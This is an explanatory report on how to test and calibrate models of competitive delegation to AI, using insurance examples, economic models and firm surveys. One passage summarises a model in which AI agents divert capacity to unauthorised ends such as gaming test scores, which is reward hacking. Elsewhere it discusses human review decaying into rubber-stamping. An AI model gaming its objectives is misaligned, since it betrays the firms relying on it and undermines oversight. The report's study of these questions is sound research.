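# Testing and Calibrating Models of Competitive Delegation to AI

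## What competitive delegation models claim and what would count as a test

Competitive delegation occurs when an organisation hands more decisions to automated systems than it would if it had no rivals, because its rivals are doing the same or might do so. Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have modelled this process, some in words and some in equations. The models concern measurable things, such as how many decisions software makes and which firms grow, so data can in principle contradict them.

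Suppose, for example, that a customer reports a stolen bicycle and the insurer has to decide whether to pay. A clerk can read the file and decide, software can settle the claim in seconds, or software can propose an answer for a clerk to check. If one insurer drops the clerk, it can pay the same day, save the clerk's wages and cut its premiums. Customers then begin to leave a second insurer, where clerks still check every file. Its managers may think the check is worth having, because the software sometimes pays a fraudster or refuses an honest customer, but they now have to either drop it or keep losing business.

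In both cases the market has more claims that nobody checks. If the second insurer drops its clerks, the rise is a within-firm change, because an existing firm has altered its own practice. If it keeps them and loses business to the firm that delegates more, the rise is a selection effect.

Real insurers already work partly this way. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells most of its policies through a chatbot, stated in its annual report for 2025 that it automated roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. Its claims bot passes claims to human experts if it has no authority to settle them or if they raise concerns.

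### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of the idea is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need human labour and judgement to run. If machines come to do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends, and people may lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. In the economic part of the argument, competition drives much of this change. Firms that keep strict human oversight would fall behind firms that cede control to AI, perhaps until they could no longer compete. The paper cites earlier versions of the argument, including a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which describes institutions that automate internally to work faster and then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies.

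This argument was about the future, and the same paper proposes tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money they spend unsupervised. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), Raymond Douglas, one of the co-authors, described the search for indicators as the project he most wished he could do himself. In an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux said delegation needs deliberate watching because each act of it may make perfect sense, and there may be no dramatic moment at which anyone notices a loss. He suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is.

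Douglas also warned against reading the original paper as a claim about competition alone. Technology can make people act against their own interests even when it gives nobody a competitive advantage, and a group can seek influence without pressure from rivals. A test of competitive delegation therefore tests one part of the gradual disempowerment argument, though probably the part that firms' records are most informative about.

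### Delegation share, review rate and override rate

The delegation share is the fraction of decisions that an automated system makes. The review rate is the fraction of those decisions that a person checks before they take effect. The override rate is the fraction of the checked decisions that the person changes or rejects.

Measuring a delegation share requires first defining the set of decisions it covers. Lemonade's bot takes the first report of a loss 96% of the time, but the comparable figure for settling a claim is 55%. The 96% figure is therefore the wrong measure of the company's delegation share. Neither figure can be used to calculate a review rate or an override rate.

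The three quantities can change separately. The table shows a hypothetical insurer that receives 1,000 claims a month, at a starting point and after three different changes.

| Situation | Software decides | Clerks check | Clerks change | Delegation share | Review rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 200 | 20 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| More delegation, more checking | 800 | 640 | 64 | 80% | 80% | 10% |
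| Clerks check only doubtful claims | 400 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Clerks sign everything | 400 | 400 | 2 | 40% | 100% | 0.5% |

At the starting point, 200 automated decisions a month go out unchecked. In the second row, the delegation share doubles, but unchecked decisions fall to 160 because the insurer has assigned more clerks to checking. In the third row, the delegation share does not change, and unchecked decisions rise to 360. A survey that measured only how much the insurer uses AI would show a large change in the second row and none in the third.

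The override rate is the hardest of the three to interpret. It quadruples in the third row because the clerks have stopped looking at the easy claims, even though the software is no worse. In the last row it falls almost to zero, which could mean that the software has become very accurate or that the clerks have stopped reading.

### When a signature stands in for a check

American health insurance provides an example of the last kind. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained documents from the insurer Cigna about a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*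 quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." Cigna said it had built the system to speed up the approval of certain routine claims, according to a later article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. On paper, a doctor had decided every one of these cases, so a review rate that counted signatures would have been 100%.

People can keep approving AI's work after they have stopped checking it. One reason is volume. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many verification requests may start to approve by habit. Another reason is liability. The same paper adopts the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a person has no real control over an outcome but is there to take the blame. Where the law requires a doctor's or a clerk's approval, the signature keeps its legal value to the firm even if the person no longer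 checks the work. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that in organisations that make AI easier to deploy without strengthening human authority over it, approvers will increasingly ratify decisions and less often reconstruct the reasons for them.

Planted errors are one way to tell the two apart. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, suggests sending reviewers cases that they ought to reject and counting how many they let through. Suppose the invented insurer slipped 20 plainly fraudulent claims into the clerks' queue. If the clerks caught 18, an override rate of 0.5% on the ordinary claims would suggest that the software makes few mistakes. If they caught only one, the low rate could simply mean that they were missing the software's mistakes. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out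 that American airport security already runs tests like this by showing false images of weapons on screeners' X-ray displays. They add that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. A commenter on the online post noted that planted errors also do not expose an organisation whose staff correctly spot a problem and then do nothing about it, for instance from fear of liability.

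### Three questions that need separate evidence

Writers on the subject often treat three questions together: whether delegation is rising, whether competition is the cause, and whether delegation ends in a loss of human control. Good evidence on one question can make claims about the others seem better supported than they are.

The work of Pistillo and colleagues on AI companies is a useful case because it addresses the trend, its cause and human control. They report that AI systems write more than 90% of the code that the AI developer Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that people at leading developers look at less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal AI agents do. (That is not quite a review rate in the sense used here, since people do much of this looking after the agents have acted.) They give two reasons for companies to delegate more. First, once software does most of a process,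 the steps left to people hold up everything else, so automating the next step brings a larger gain than automating the previous one did. Second, an early lead over other developers might become permanent. Only the second reason requires rivals, since a company without any would still want to remove its bottlenecks. The figures on code and review fit either reason equally well. The researchers also report that people still set the overall direction and make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop. They warn that a company may later hand these over to a system whose aims differ from its own.

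A trend can also be well documented without its cause being known. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that exchanges with the potential to disempower the user had become more common over time in its user-feedback data, but left the reasons uncertain. That study concerns individuals, not firms, but a rising delegation share in insurance would likewise not show why delegation was rising.

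People can delegate a great deal to AI without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their effective influence and also, for good, any realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on machines does not meet that standard, and neither does a temporary handover. An insurer that lets software settle 95% of its claims could reverse course within days if it kept experienced clerks, read a sample of claims every week and could switch the system off. An insurer that had automated only 60% would find that harder if nobody left on its staff knew how to assess a claim. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, as well as track who makes the decisions now.

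Delegation counts can also understate a loss. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux described "agenda control", in which people keep the final choice but an AI system determines which options they see. For example, if a clerk decided every claim from a summary written by software, none of those decisions would count as delegated.

Some critics doubt that more delegation means less control. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argued that handing decisions to AI systems that reliably pursue human aims could increase people's effective control, since people are often incompetent or selfish. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly allows that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Davidson also pointed out that the leaders of a few large states and AI companies have strong selfish reasons not to lose control,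 and asked how strong the pressure to compete is relative to those reasons. Showing that some competitive pressure exists would not answer that question, because it depends on how large the pressure is.

### The rival explanation: AI became cheaper and better

Firms also automate to save money, which they would have reason to do even without rivals. Competitive pressure is the part of a firm's motive that comes from what its rivals do or what it expects them to do. The simplest alternative to competitive delegation is that software became cheaper and better, and firms would have handed over the same decisions without competitive pressure. This is a strong explanation, and any test of competitive delegation has to distinguish between the two.

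Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* reports that the cost of handling a pet insurance claim fell each year, from $44 in 2021 through $34, $25 and $19 to $14 in 2025. Larger scale may account for part of the fall, but the company credits AI with a growing share of it. An insurer with a monopoly would have the same incentive to save that $30 per claim. The delegation share would therefore be expected to rise, at Lemonade or across the whole industry, whether or not insurers were responding to each other.

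In practice the two motives, competition and saving on staff, occur together, so a manager who cites both is probably telling the truth. PYMNTS's *Lemonade and Porch Show AI Is Rewriting Insurance Math* reports that 38% of car insurance customers fall into the least satisfied group when payments are late, and that this pushes insurers to automate. This motive is partly competitive, because dissatisfied customers cost an insurer most when they can switch to a faster one. The article also describes the saving in staff, reporting that Lemonade's premiums now exceed $1 million per employee.

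What matters, then, is how much each contributes. If an insurer would automate half its claims with no rivals and automates 70% with them, competitive delegation accounts for 20 percentage points. The 70% is in the insurer's records. The 50% is not in anybody's, because it describes a market that does not exist. (Economic models sometimes use another yardstick. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask whether competition makes firms automate beyond what is best for all of them together, which is a different amount from what each would choose alone.)

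### Identification, calibration and prediction

Identification is the problem of whether the available kind of data, even in unlimited quantity, could be used to distinguish one explanation from another. Suppose that over four years software cuts the cost of settling a claim by $30, and every insurer in a market raises its delegation share from 20% to 70%. One analyst says each dollar saved raises an insurer's share by 1.67 percentage points and rivals have no effect, which gives the observed 50-point rise. A second analyst says each dollar saved raises the share by only 0.83 points, or 25 in all, and insurers also match half of their rivals' 50-point rise, which accounts for the other 25.

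Both accounts fit perfectly. Data on a thousand more insurers in the same position would not tell them apart, because costs and rivals' behaviour changed together everywhere. A single insurer with the same $30 saving might distinguish between them if a regulation held its rivals at 20%, because the first analyst would expect its share to reach 70% and the second would expect 45%.

Calibration means choosing a model's parameter values so that its output matches selected facts. Modellers often borrow these values from other settings, and borrowed values deserve a close look. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year and a further 9% through disuse. The grounds for the 8% include studies that found people losing 10–15% of a skill per month when they relied on AI. A loss of 10% a month would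 come to about 72% over a year. The paper also tries other annual rates, but none above 15%. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, calibrate a model of human capability and delegation to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and derive a threshold for catastrophic loss of capability. The model's axioms concern learning and forgetting, so a good match would support a claim about dependence on machines but would not test the role of rival firms.

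Even a close fit to the past is weak evidence, because quite different models can achieve it. For example, a curve that falls by 25% a year passes within about a dollar of each of the five pet-claim costs, and a straight line that falls by $7.50 a year comes within about $2.20. For 2026 the curve gives roughly $10.50 and the line $4.70, and by 2027 the line is below zero. Figures that the modeller had not seen when choosing the model would soon distinguish the two.

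To test competitive delegation, the new data must also cover a case where it and the cheaper-and-better explanation predict different results. Both predict that insurers will automate more claims next year, so a correct forecast of that rise would favour neither. Of the two, only competitive delegation predicts that an insurer will become more likely to dismiss its clerks when its closest rival has just done so and its own software has not changed in price or quality.

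## What the formal models predict

In the opening example, one insurer's decision to drop its clerks puts pressure on the other to do the same. Not all formal models of automation include this kind of pressure. The most fully developed model predicts that firms automate more when they have more rivals, but that no firm reacts to what a particular rival does. Others explain the loss of human review without any rivals. Data could therefore contradict one of these models without contradicting another.

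### How rivals raise automation in the layoff model

*The AI Layoff Trap* starts from the premise that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with software saves money, but the worker then has less to spend, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other firms. Each firm ignores the part of the loss that falls on its rivals, so together they automate more than is good for any of them.

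The model has N identical firms. Each has L tasks and chooses a fraction α of them to automate. A worker costs w per task and software costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and k sets how quickly the cost of integrating the software rises as they move to harder ones. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on these firms' products, and people who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their lost wages through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w of spending from the market.

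All the firms sell the same quantity at the same price. They split the market's revenue equally, so each bears only 1/N of any fall in spending. If R is the sum of the fractions that a firm's rivals automate, the firm's profit is

π = Π₀ + L[α(s − ℓ/N) − ½kα² − (ℓ/N)R]

Here Π₀ is the profit the firm would make if nobody automated. The first term in the brackets is the firm's saving on labour minus its share of the spending lost through its own layoffs. The second is the cost of integrating the software, and the third is the revenue the firm loses because of its rivals' layoffs.

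Raising α slightly changes profit by L(s − ℓ/N − kα) per unit of α. This is positive at first and falls as the remaining tasks get harder. The firm does best where it reaches zero, which gives

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss ℓ and choose (s − ℓ)/k. The rate they choose separately is higher by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. These results hold as long as the rates are between 0 and 1. A monopolist bears the whole loss in spending, so it also chooses the cooperative rate. In this model, then, competing firms exceed the rate they would choose together by the same amount as they exceed the rate a firm would choose without rivals, although the two amounts could differ in other models.

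The paper's illustrative values are a software cost of 30% of the wage, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.30. With the wage set at 1, s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. The table also sets k equal to the wage. Its last column shows each firm's profit gain relative to no automation, as a percentage of its original wage bill.

| Number of firms | Automation rate | Excess over the cooperative rate | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
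| 1 | 0.350 | 0 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.175 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 0.630 | 0.280 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.315 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.697 | 0.347 | 0.1% |
| No limit | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0% |

Half of the total effect of competition comes from adding a second firm. Adding more firms beyond ten raises the automation rate by at most 3.5 percentage points, which would be hard to detect. If software cost 25% of the wage instead of 30%, the automation rate would be 5 points higher in every row. A small difference in software costs between two markets could therefore hide the effect of competition or be mistaken for it. The best comparison would be between monopolies and markets with several firms, but monopolies often differ from other markets in regulation and many other ways.

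The value of λ is also a problem. At 0.5, workers spend half their income on the firms' products. That might describe a broad part of an economy, but it cannot describe an industry such as insurance. If insurance workers spent 5% of their income on insurance, the predicted rate would differ by only 3.5 points between a monopoly and an unlimited number of insurers. Treating the whole economy as one market makes 0.5 more realistic, but every economy has so many firms that the predicted rate would be close to 0.70 everywhere, leaving almost no variation with which to measure the effect.

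### The number of rivals matters, but their choices do not

In the profit formula, the rivals' automation R appears only in the last term, which does not contain α, so rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's profit by the same amount whatever the firm does. With ten firms, each does best by automating 66.5% of its tasks, whether the other nine automate everything or nothing. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

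The baseline model therefore predicts that the number of firms has an effect and that firms do not imitate each other. Evidence that insurers ignore each other's decisions about clerks would count against the story of the two insurers but not against this model. Evidence of strong imitation would mean that the model is missing something important.

An extension of the model assumes that software produces more per task than a worker does, so a firm that automates more than its rivals gains market share. Every firm then automates more than in the original model, and because they all do, their market shares stay the same. The cooperative rate of automation does not change, so the excess over it grows. The paper calls this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place.

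Even so, the extension does not produce imitation among similar firms. Differentiating a firm's revenue by its own automation and then by a rival's shows how the firm's incentive to automate changes when that rival automates more. If all firms start at the same size, the incentive stays the same with two firms and falls slightly with three or more, because the rival's extra output lowers the price of everything the firm might add. Only a firm with more than half the market's output would respond by automating more. To produce a chain reaction, a model needs another assumption, such as that customers all move to the cheapest seller or that managers learn from a rival's success that the software works. The paper discusses the first of these, a form of price competition, but does not model it formally.

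Competitive pressure is also hard to test for because managers may learn from a rival's success. An insurer might dismiss its clerks after a rival does because it fears losing customers, or because the rival has shown that the software can be trusted. Only the first reason is competitive pressure, but both would appear in the data as a response to rivals.

### Falling profits as a possible sign

*The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a different sign, falling profits during mass layoffs. Its argument is that a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits, so a fall would suggest that firms were reducing their own customers' spending. According to the paper, the problem should be worst in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI. It suggests looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial institutions, where regulatory reporting makes both adoption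 and revenue easier to see. By the paper's own account, the sign requires larger and faster layoffs than had occurred when the paper appeared in March 2026.

The table shows that, with the model's illustrative values, competition reduces the gain from automation but never pushes profits below their starting level. In a market with very many firms, profits would fall below that level only if ℓ were more than half of s, and with these values it is exactly half. Steady profits are therefore not enough to reject the model. Falling profits would not confirm it either, because firms in an ordinary price war also pass their savings on to customers while still paying for the new software.

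Another model has almost the opposite result for profits. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (*Strategy Science*) considers a market where every firm lets an AI system choose its business model. The systems learn only about the options they try. Eventually they predict their own results almost perfectly and stop experimenting, even if better options exist. Firms can earn high profits in this state, so profits need not collapse when every firm delegates its strategy.

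### Why a firm might stop reviewing without any rivals

In the layoff model, α is both the share of tasks that software performs and the share of the workforce that loses its job, so it resembles a delegation share. The model has no reviewers, so nothing in it corresponds to the review rate. The most useful theory of the review rate concerns a single firm.

*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* is a 2025 working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the paper found that the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers must make an effort to check work that is almost always right.

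Suppose a clerk reviews insurance claims processed by software. Reading a claim properly costs the clerk $1 worth of effort and always catches any mistake. The insurer cannot see whether the clerk has read a claim, so it pays a bonus for each claim that turns out to be correct. Reading improves the clerk's chance of a bonus only when the software has made a mistake. If the software is wrong on 10% of claims, the bonus must be at least $10 to make reading worthwhile. If it is wrong on 1%, the bonus must be at least $100. Checking also becomes less valuable to the insurer as the error rate falls. If each uncaught mistake costs $500, checking saves $50 per claim at the higher error rate and $5 at the lower one. The insurer would therefore pay for careful review only at the higher error rate.

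Yin, Su and Li proved a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). When pay rises in proportion to accuracy and reviewers care only about their average earnings, the cost of sustaining a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the software's error rate. More elaborate schemes, including spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, may slow this growth, but the cost has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

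Human review can continue as AI improves if the firm pays reviewers for something other than accuracy. Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. If the insurer planted mistakes in 5% of claims and paid $20 for each one corrected, careful reading would earn the clerk an average of $1 per claim however good the software became. Someone would have to prepare mistakes that the clerk couldn't tell from real ones. Still, the result weakens any claim that better AI will inevitably end human review.

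Wharton lists three ways firms may react to the paradox. They may delay adopting the better system, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The theory therefore does not always predict less review. When it does, review falls because the software makes fewer errors, and a monopolist would also cut review for that reason. A fall in review rates as AI improves is thus poor evidence of competitive pressure. A faster fall in crowded markets, among firms using equally reliable software, would be much better evidence.

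### Checking that cannot keep up

The paradox concerns the effort of a firm's existing reviewers. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) ask how much of AI's work people could afford to check. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things a person can.) In their model, a firm automates a task when software does it for less than the human wage. Having people check the result is affordable only if it costs less than B, the most the firm is willing to pay for checking.

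The cost of checking a task is w × t/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before a mistake would come to light, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A wrong payment for a stolen bicycle may show up within weeks, whereas a badly priced liability policy may look sound for years. Tasks like pricing the policy are expensive to check because someone must answer for the outcome throughout that time.

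The verifiable share is the portion of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check. Suppose that AI can cheaply do 30% of all tasks, and that people can afford to check those and another 10% that AI cannot yet do. If AI improves until it can do 80% of tasks while people can still check only 40%, at least half of the automated work goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues define the verifiable share as a fraction of all tasks but treat it as a fraction of automated tasks when they calculate risk. In this example, the share would rise from 30% to at most 40% under the first definition and fall from 100% to at most 50% under the second. Anyone measuring the share would have to choose a definition before looking at the data.

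Automation can then reduce the supply of people able to check. In the model, workers gain experience from hands-on work and deliberate practice, and lose a constant fraction of it each year. Their experience eventually settles at a level proportional to the total time they spend on both activities. If hands-on work fell from 60% of people's time to 30%, while practice stayed at 10%, experience would eventually fall by 43%. The cost of checking a given task would rise by 75% if wages stayed the same. If workers lost 10% of their experience each year, half of this decline would take about seven years, so a firm that stopped hiring juniors could appear well supervised for some time.

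Some of the model's other predictions would complicate a survey of how much firms review AI work. The model predicts that firms will keep hiring expert checkers where mistakes are costly to the firm itself, as in health care or finance, but will check samples instead of everything. Firms may also use AI to check AI. The recorded amount of checking would then look stable, even though the two systems could miss the same errors. Counting only checks by people in the review rate would avoid part of this problem.

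Neither of the two tests in Catalini and colleagues' core model includes a rival, although they often write about competitive pressure. Each test depends on the firm's own costs, its experts and its budget for checking, so a monopolist with the same numbers would leave the same tasks unchecked.

### Markets can also restrain AI agents

Competition need not worsen every problem that delegation creates. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models what AI agents do with the authority that firms give them. An agent can divert computing capacity from useful work to something its owner did not authorise, such as scoring well on a test without solving the underlying problem. It values both the firm's expected profit and its own score, and it diverts capacity until the gain in score from one more unit would only just offset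 the loss in expected profit.

Falling wages then limit how much capacity agents divert. If agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work for their employees to build on, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. For example, suppose output rises with labour to the power 0.5 and with useful AI work to the power 0.3. If agents diverted a fifth of the capacity they had been using productively, the profit from another unit of useful work would rise by about 17%, compared with only 9% if wages did not adjust.

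A shared risk weakens this restraint. The model assumes that diversion makes a loss affecting the whole economy more likely, and that such a loss would reduce firms' incomes without touching the agents' scores. If the loss would destroy half of all income and its probability rose from 2% to 20%, firms would expect to keep 90% of their profits instead of 99%. Useful work would become less attractive to the agents, and they would divert still more. As a result, the same economy can have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a great deal. (With values that Pinter obtained by asking language models, only an outcome with little diversion exists.)

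Testing this requires knowing how much capacity agents divert, which ordinary company accounts do not show. A prediction about verification is more practical to test. If every firm pays for more checks on its agents, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. A trial at a single firm would therefore overstate what the same checks could achieve across the economy.

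In the model, markets can deploy too much AI or too little. In a one-sector economy, firms may install more AI capacity than is good for people overall. In an example with two sectors, they install too little in one, because expanding that sector would raise prices in the other and draw the other sector's agents back to useful work. A high level of delegation therefore doesn't by itself show that competition has pushed delegation too far.

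### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux measure control by which groups can determine an outcome. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A group is a decisive coalition if its members can determine the outcome by agreeing. The coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

An insurer might decide large claims by a majority vote of three managers. Any two of them can settle a claim, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. If an AI system replaces one manager, only one of the three coalitions is entirely human. If AI systems replace two managers, none is, and the two systems can settle every claim without the remaining manager. The minimal coalitions have two members in every case. Moon and Boudreaux therefore propose tracking the size and composition of minimal coalitions, and how decisive coalitions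 are distributed.

The models also have an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A company whose founder makes every decision is already in that state, so the measure indicates a loss of human control only if we also know who is in the coalition. It also depends on how well the formal rules match what people do. Under the formal rules, the Cigna doctors who rejected claims without opening the files would still count as members of every decisive coalition.

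This model forecasts less than the others considered here. It identifies ways people can lose their place in decisions, but it has no equation for how competition would drive that process or how fast. It is useful for testing because researchers could apply the same count to firms with many rivals and firms with none. If competition drives delegation, people should disappear from the minimal coalitions sooner where firms have more rivals or where rivals have already removed people from theirs.

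### Survival, rules and reversals

The idea that careful firms go out of business comes mainly from the verbal argument. In the baseline layoff model, all firms are identical and none closes, but its equations can be used to calculate what a firm would lose by holding out. With ten firms and the values used above, a firm that automated nothing would take in the same revenue as each of its nine automating rivals, but its profit would be lower by about 24% of its original wage bill. Few firms could bear that for long. The entire difference comes from the rivals' lower costs, so it would exist even if they had all automated purely to save money. Gaps in growth and survival can therefore be evidence of a selection effect without showing why the successful firms automated.

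A market with no automation can also be under competitive pressure. In an extension of *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms can enter freely, software is easy to integrate, and each automated task removes more spending than it saves in costs. The market may then settle at a few firms that automate nothing. If one more firm entered, full automation would become the best choice for every firm, and profits would then fall too far for the entrant to recover its costs. The threat of automation keeps that firm out, even though a survey of the market would find no delegation.

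Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about governments. They describe rivalry between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In their formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If making AI safer slows its development, every country cuts safety to the minimum. As in the layoff model, the rival's capability is a separate term, so it does not change a country's best choice. The formula therefore predicts that all countries end up with lax rules, but not that one will loosen a particular rule because another has just done so. It also leaves out any benefit a country might get from safety itself, so its conclusion may be more extreme than a fuller model's.

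Several models imply that firms would find it hard to restore human decision-making once they had given it up. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux pointed to lost skills and to the cost of removing AI from many connected processes. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* models the second problem with an equation in which each period of use makes a system fit better with everything around it, which makes switching away more expensive. Both obstacles could arise without competition. Competitive pressure would also make a firm hesitate to restore human review unless its rivals did the same, even if it still had the skills, because rivals without review would undercut it.

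Reversals should still happen under some conditions. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, making firms pay for the harm their AI causes raises the budget for checking and can bring more tasks back under human review. More practice for experts, or tools that reveal mistakes sooner, would have a similar effect. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* suggests that the timing depends on profits. Managers in that model can break a stale pattern by giving the AI a new business model to consider, but they have little reason to do so while profits are high. Intervention should therefore be more common after poor results.

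The table below lists the main predictions of competitive delegation, including those from the verbal argument. A result would count against a prediction only if the data were precise enough to detect an effect of the expected size.

| Prediction | What to observe | Result that would refute it | Does the cost-saving motive alone predict the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of rivals:** firms with more rivals delegate more | Delegation shares in monopolies and competitive markets with similar software costs | Equal shares in both | No, but small differences in software costs could produce the same pattern |
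| **Review removal:** firms drop human review sooner where competition is stronger | Review rates among firms using equally reliable software, with planted errors to show whether the checks are real | Review falls no faster in competitive markets than in monopolies | It predicts the fall in review, but not a faster fall under competition |
| **Survival gaps:** firms that keep review grow more slowly or close more often | Growth and closures among firms that were similar before some of them dropped review | Firms that keep review do equally well or better | Yes, because firms with lower costs do better whatever their reason for cutting them |
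| **Response to rivals:** a firm delegates more after a close rival does | Changes in a firm's delegation share or review rate while its own software stays the same in price and quality | No response | No, but learning from a rival's success could look the same, and the baseline layoff model also predicts no response |
| **Convergence of rules:** places that compete for the same business loosen their oversight rules towards the laxest | Legal requirements for human review over time, and how exposed each place is to the others | Lasting differences, or convergence on stricter rules, among places that compete closely | Partly, because better AI could lead every government to loosen its rules independently |
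| **Reversals:** firms seldom restore review while their rivals do without it | Cases of restored review, what rivals were doing at the time, and whether the law had changed | Firms often restore review alone and keep it without losing business | Partly, because lost skills and switching costs also discourage reversals, but rivals' behaviour should make no difference |

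## Surveys of AI use and human review in firms

Most of the predictions in the table above need data on delegation shares or review rates. The largest surveys of firms measure neither, because their main question is whether a firm uses AI at all. Even on that question, two surveys from the same months gave US figures of 18% and 78%.

### What the two surveys asked

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 1.2 million businesses in rotation, contacting each one every 12 weeks for a year. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the survey included extra questions on AI (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, Census Bureau, 2026). About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms had used AI in at least one business function in the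 previous two weeks, and 22% expected to be using it within six months.

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked, "Which of the following artificial intelligence technologies, if any, does your business currently use?" The list had seven options, including text generation, machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. The share choosing at least one was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, with an average of 69%.

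The same executives reported little effect from AI use. More than 90% said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%.

### Why the figures differ fourfold

Part of the gap comes from weighting. The Census figure of 18% counts every firm equally, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. Yotzov and colleagues weighted the American answers by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts as much as a hundred firms with ten. Large firms use AI more, which raises the result. (They did the same for Britain and Germany, so their average is closer to the share of workers whose employers use AI than to the share of firms that do.)

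In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) judged that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis were probably the main cause of the 60-point gap. A Census figure that Bonney and colleagues published a month later makes this doubtful. Weighting their data by employment raised AI use from 18% to 32%, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 points. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the employment-weighted Census figure is only 60–70%, below the executives' average for the whole American economy.

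The wording probably explains much of the rest. A list of technologies reminds people of things they might not otherwise think of as AI, and "currently" covers more than the last two weeks. The Census Bureau's results show how sensitive the answers are to wording. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and then about AI used "in any of its business functions". The growth rates that Allen gives imply that use under the old wording was about 9.6% in September 2025. Under the new wording, it was about 18% by the end of the year.

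The two surveys also reached different people. About 70% of the American respondents in the executive survey were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that the people who fill in the Census form are typically not executives and may not know what their firm uses. Allen points out that such people can answer "do not know", as 10–11% did. If all of those firms used AI, the Census figure would still be only about 29%. Census respondents who wrongly answered "no" and executives who felt pressure to report using AI could widen the gap further.

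In a November 2025 survey, about 41% of American workers said they used generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) for their jobs, according to Allen. If their answers were accurate, firms where somebody uses AI must employ at least 41% of workers, and probably many more, since few firms consist entirely of users. The Census figure of 32% is therefore probably too low to measure any use at all. It may better measure use that a firm regards as part of its business, which the Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture.

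### The Census series since the change of wording

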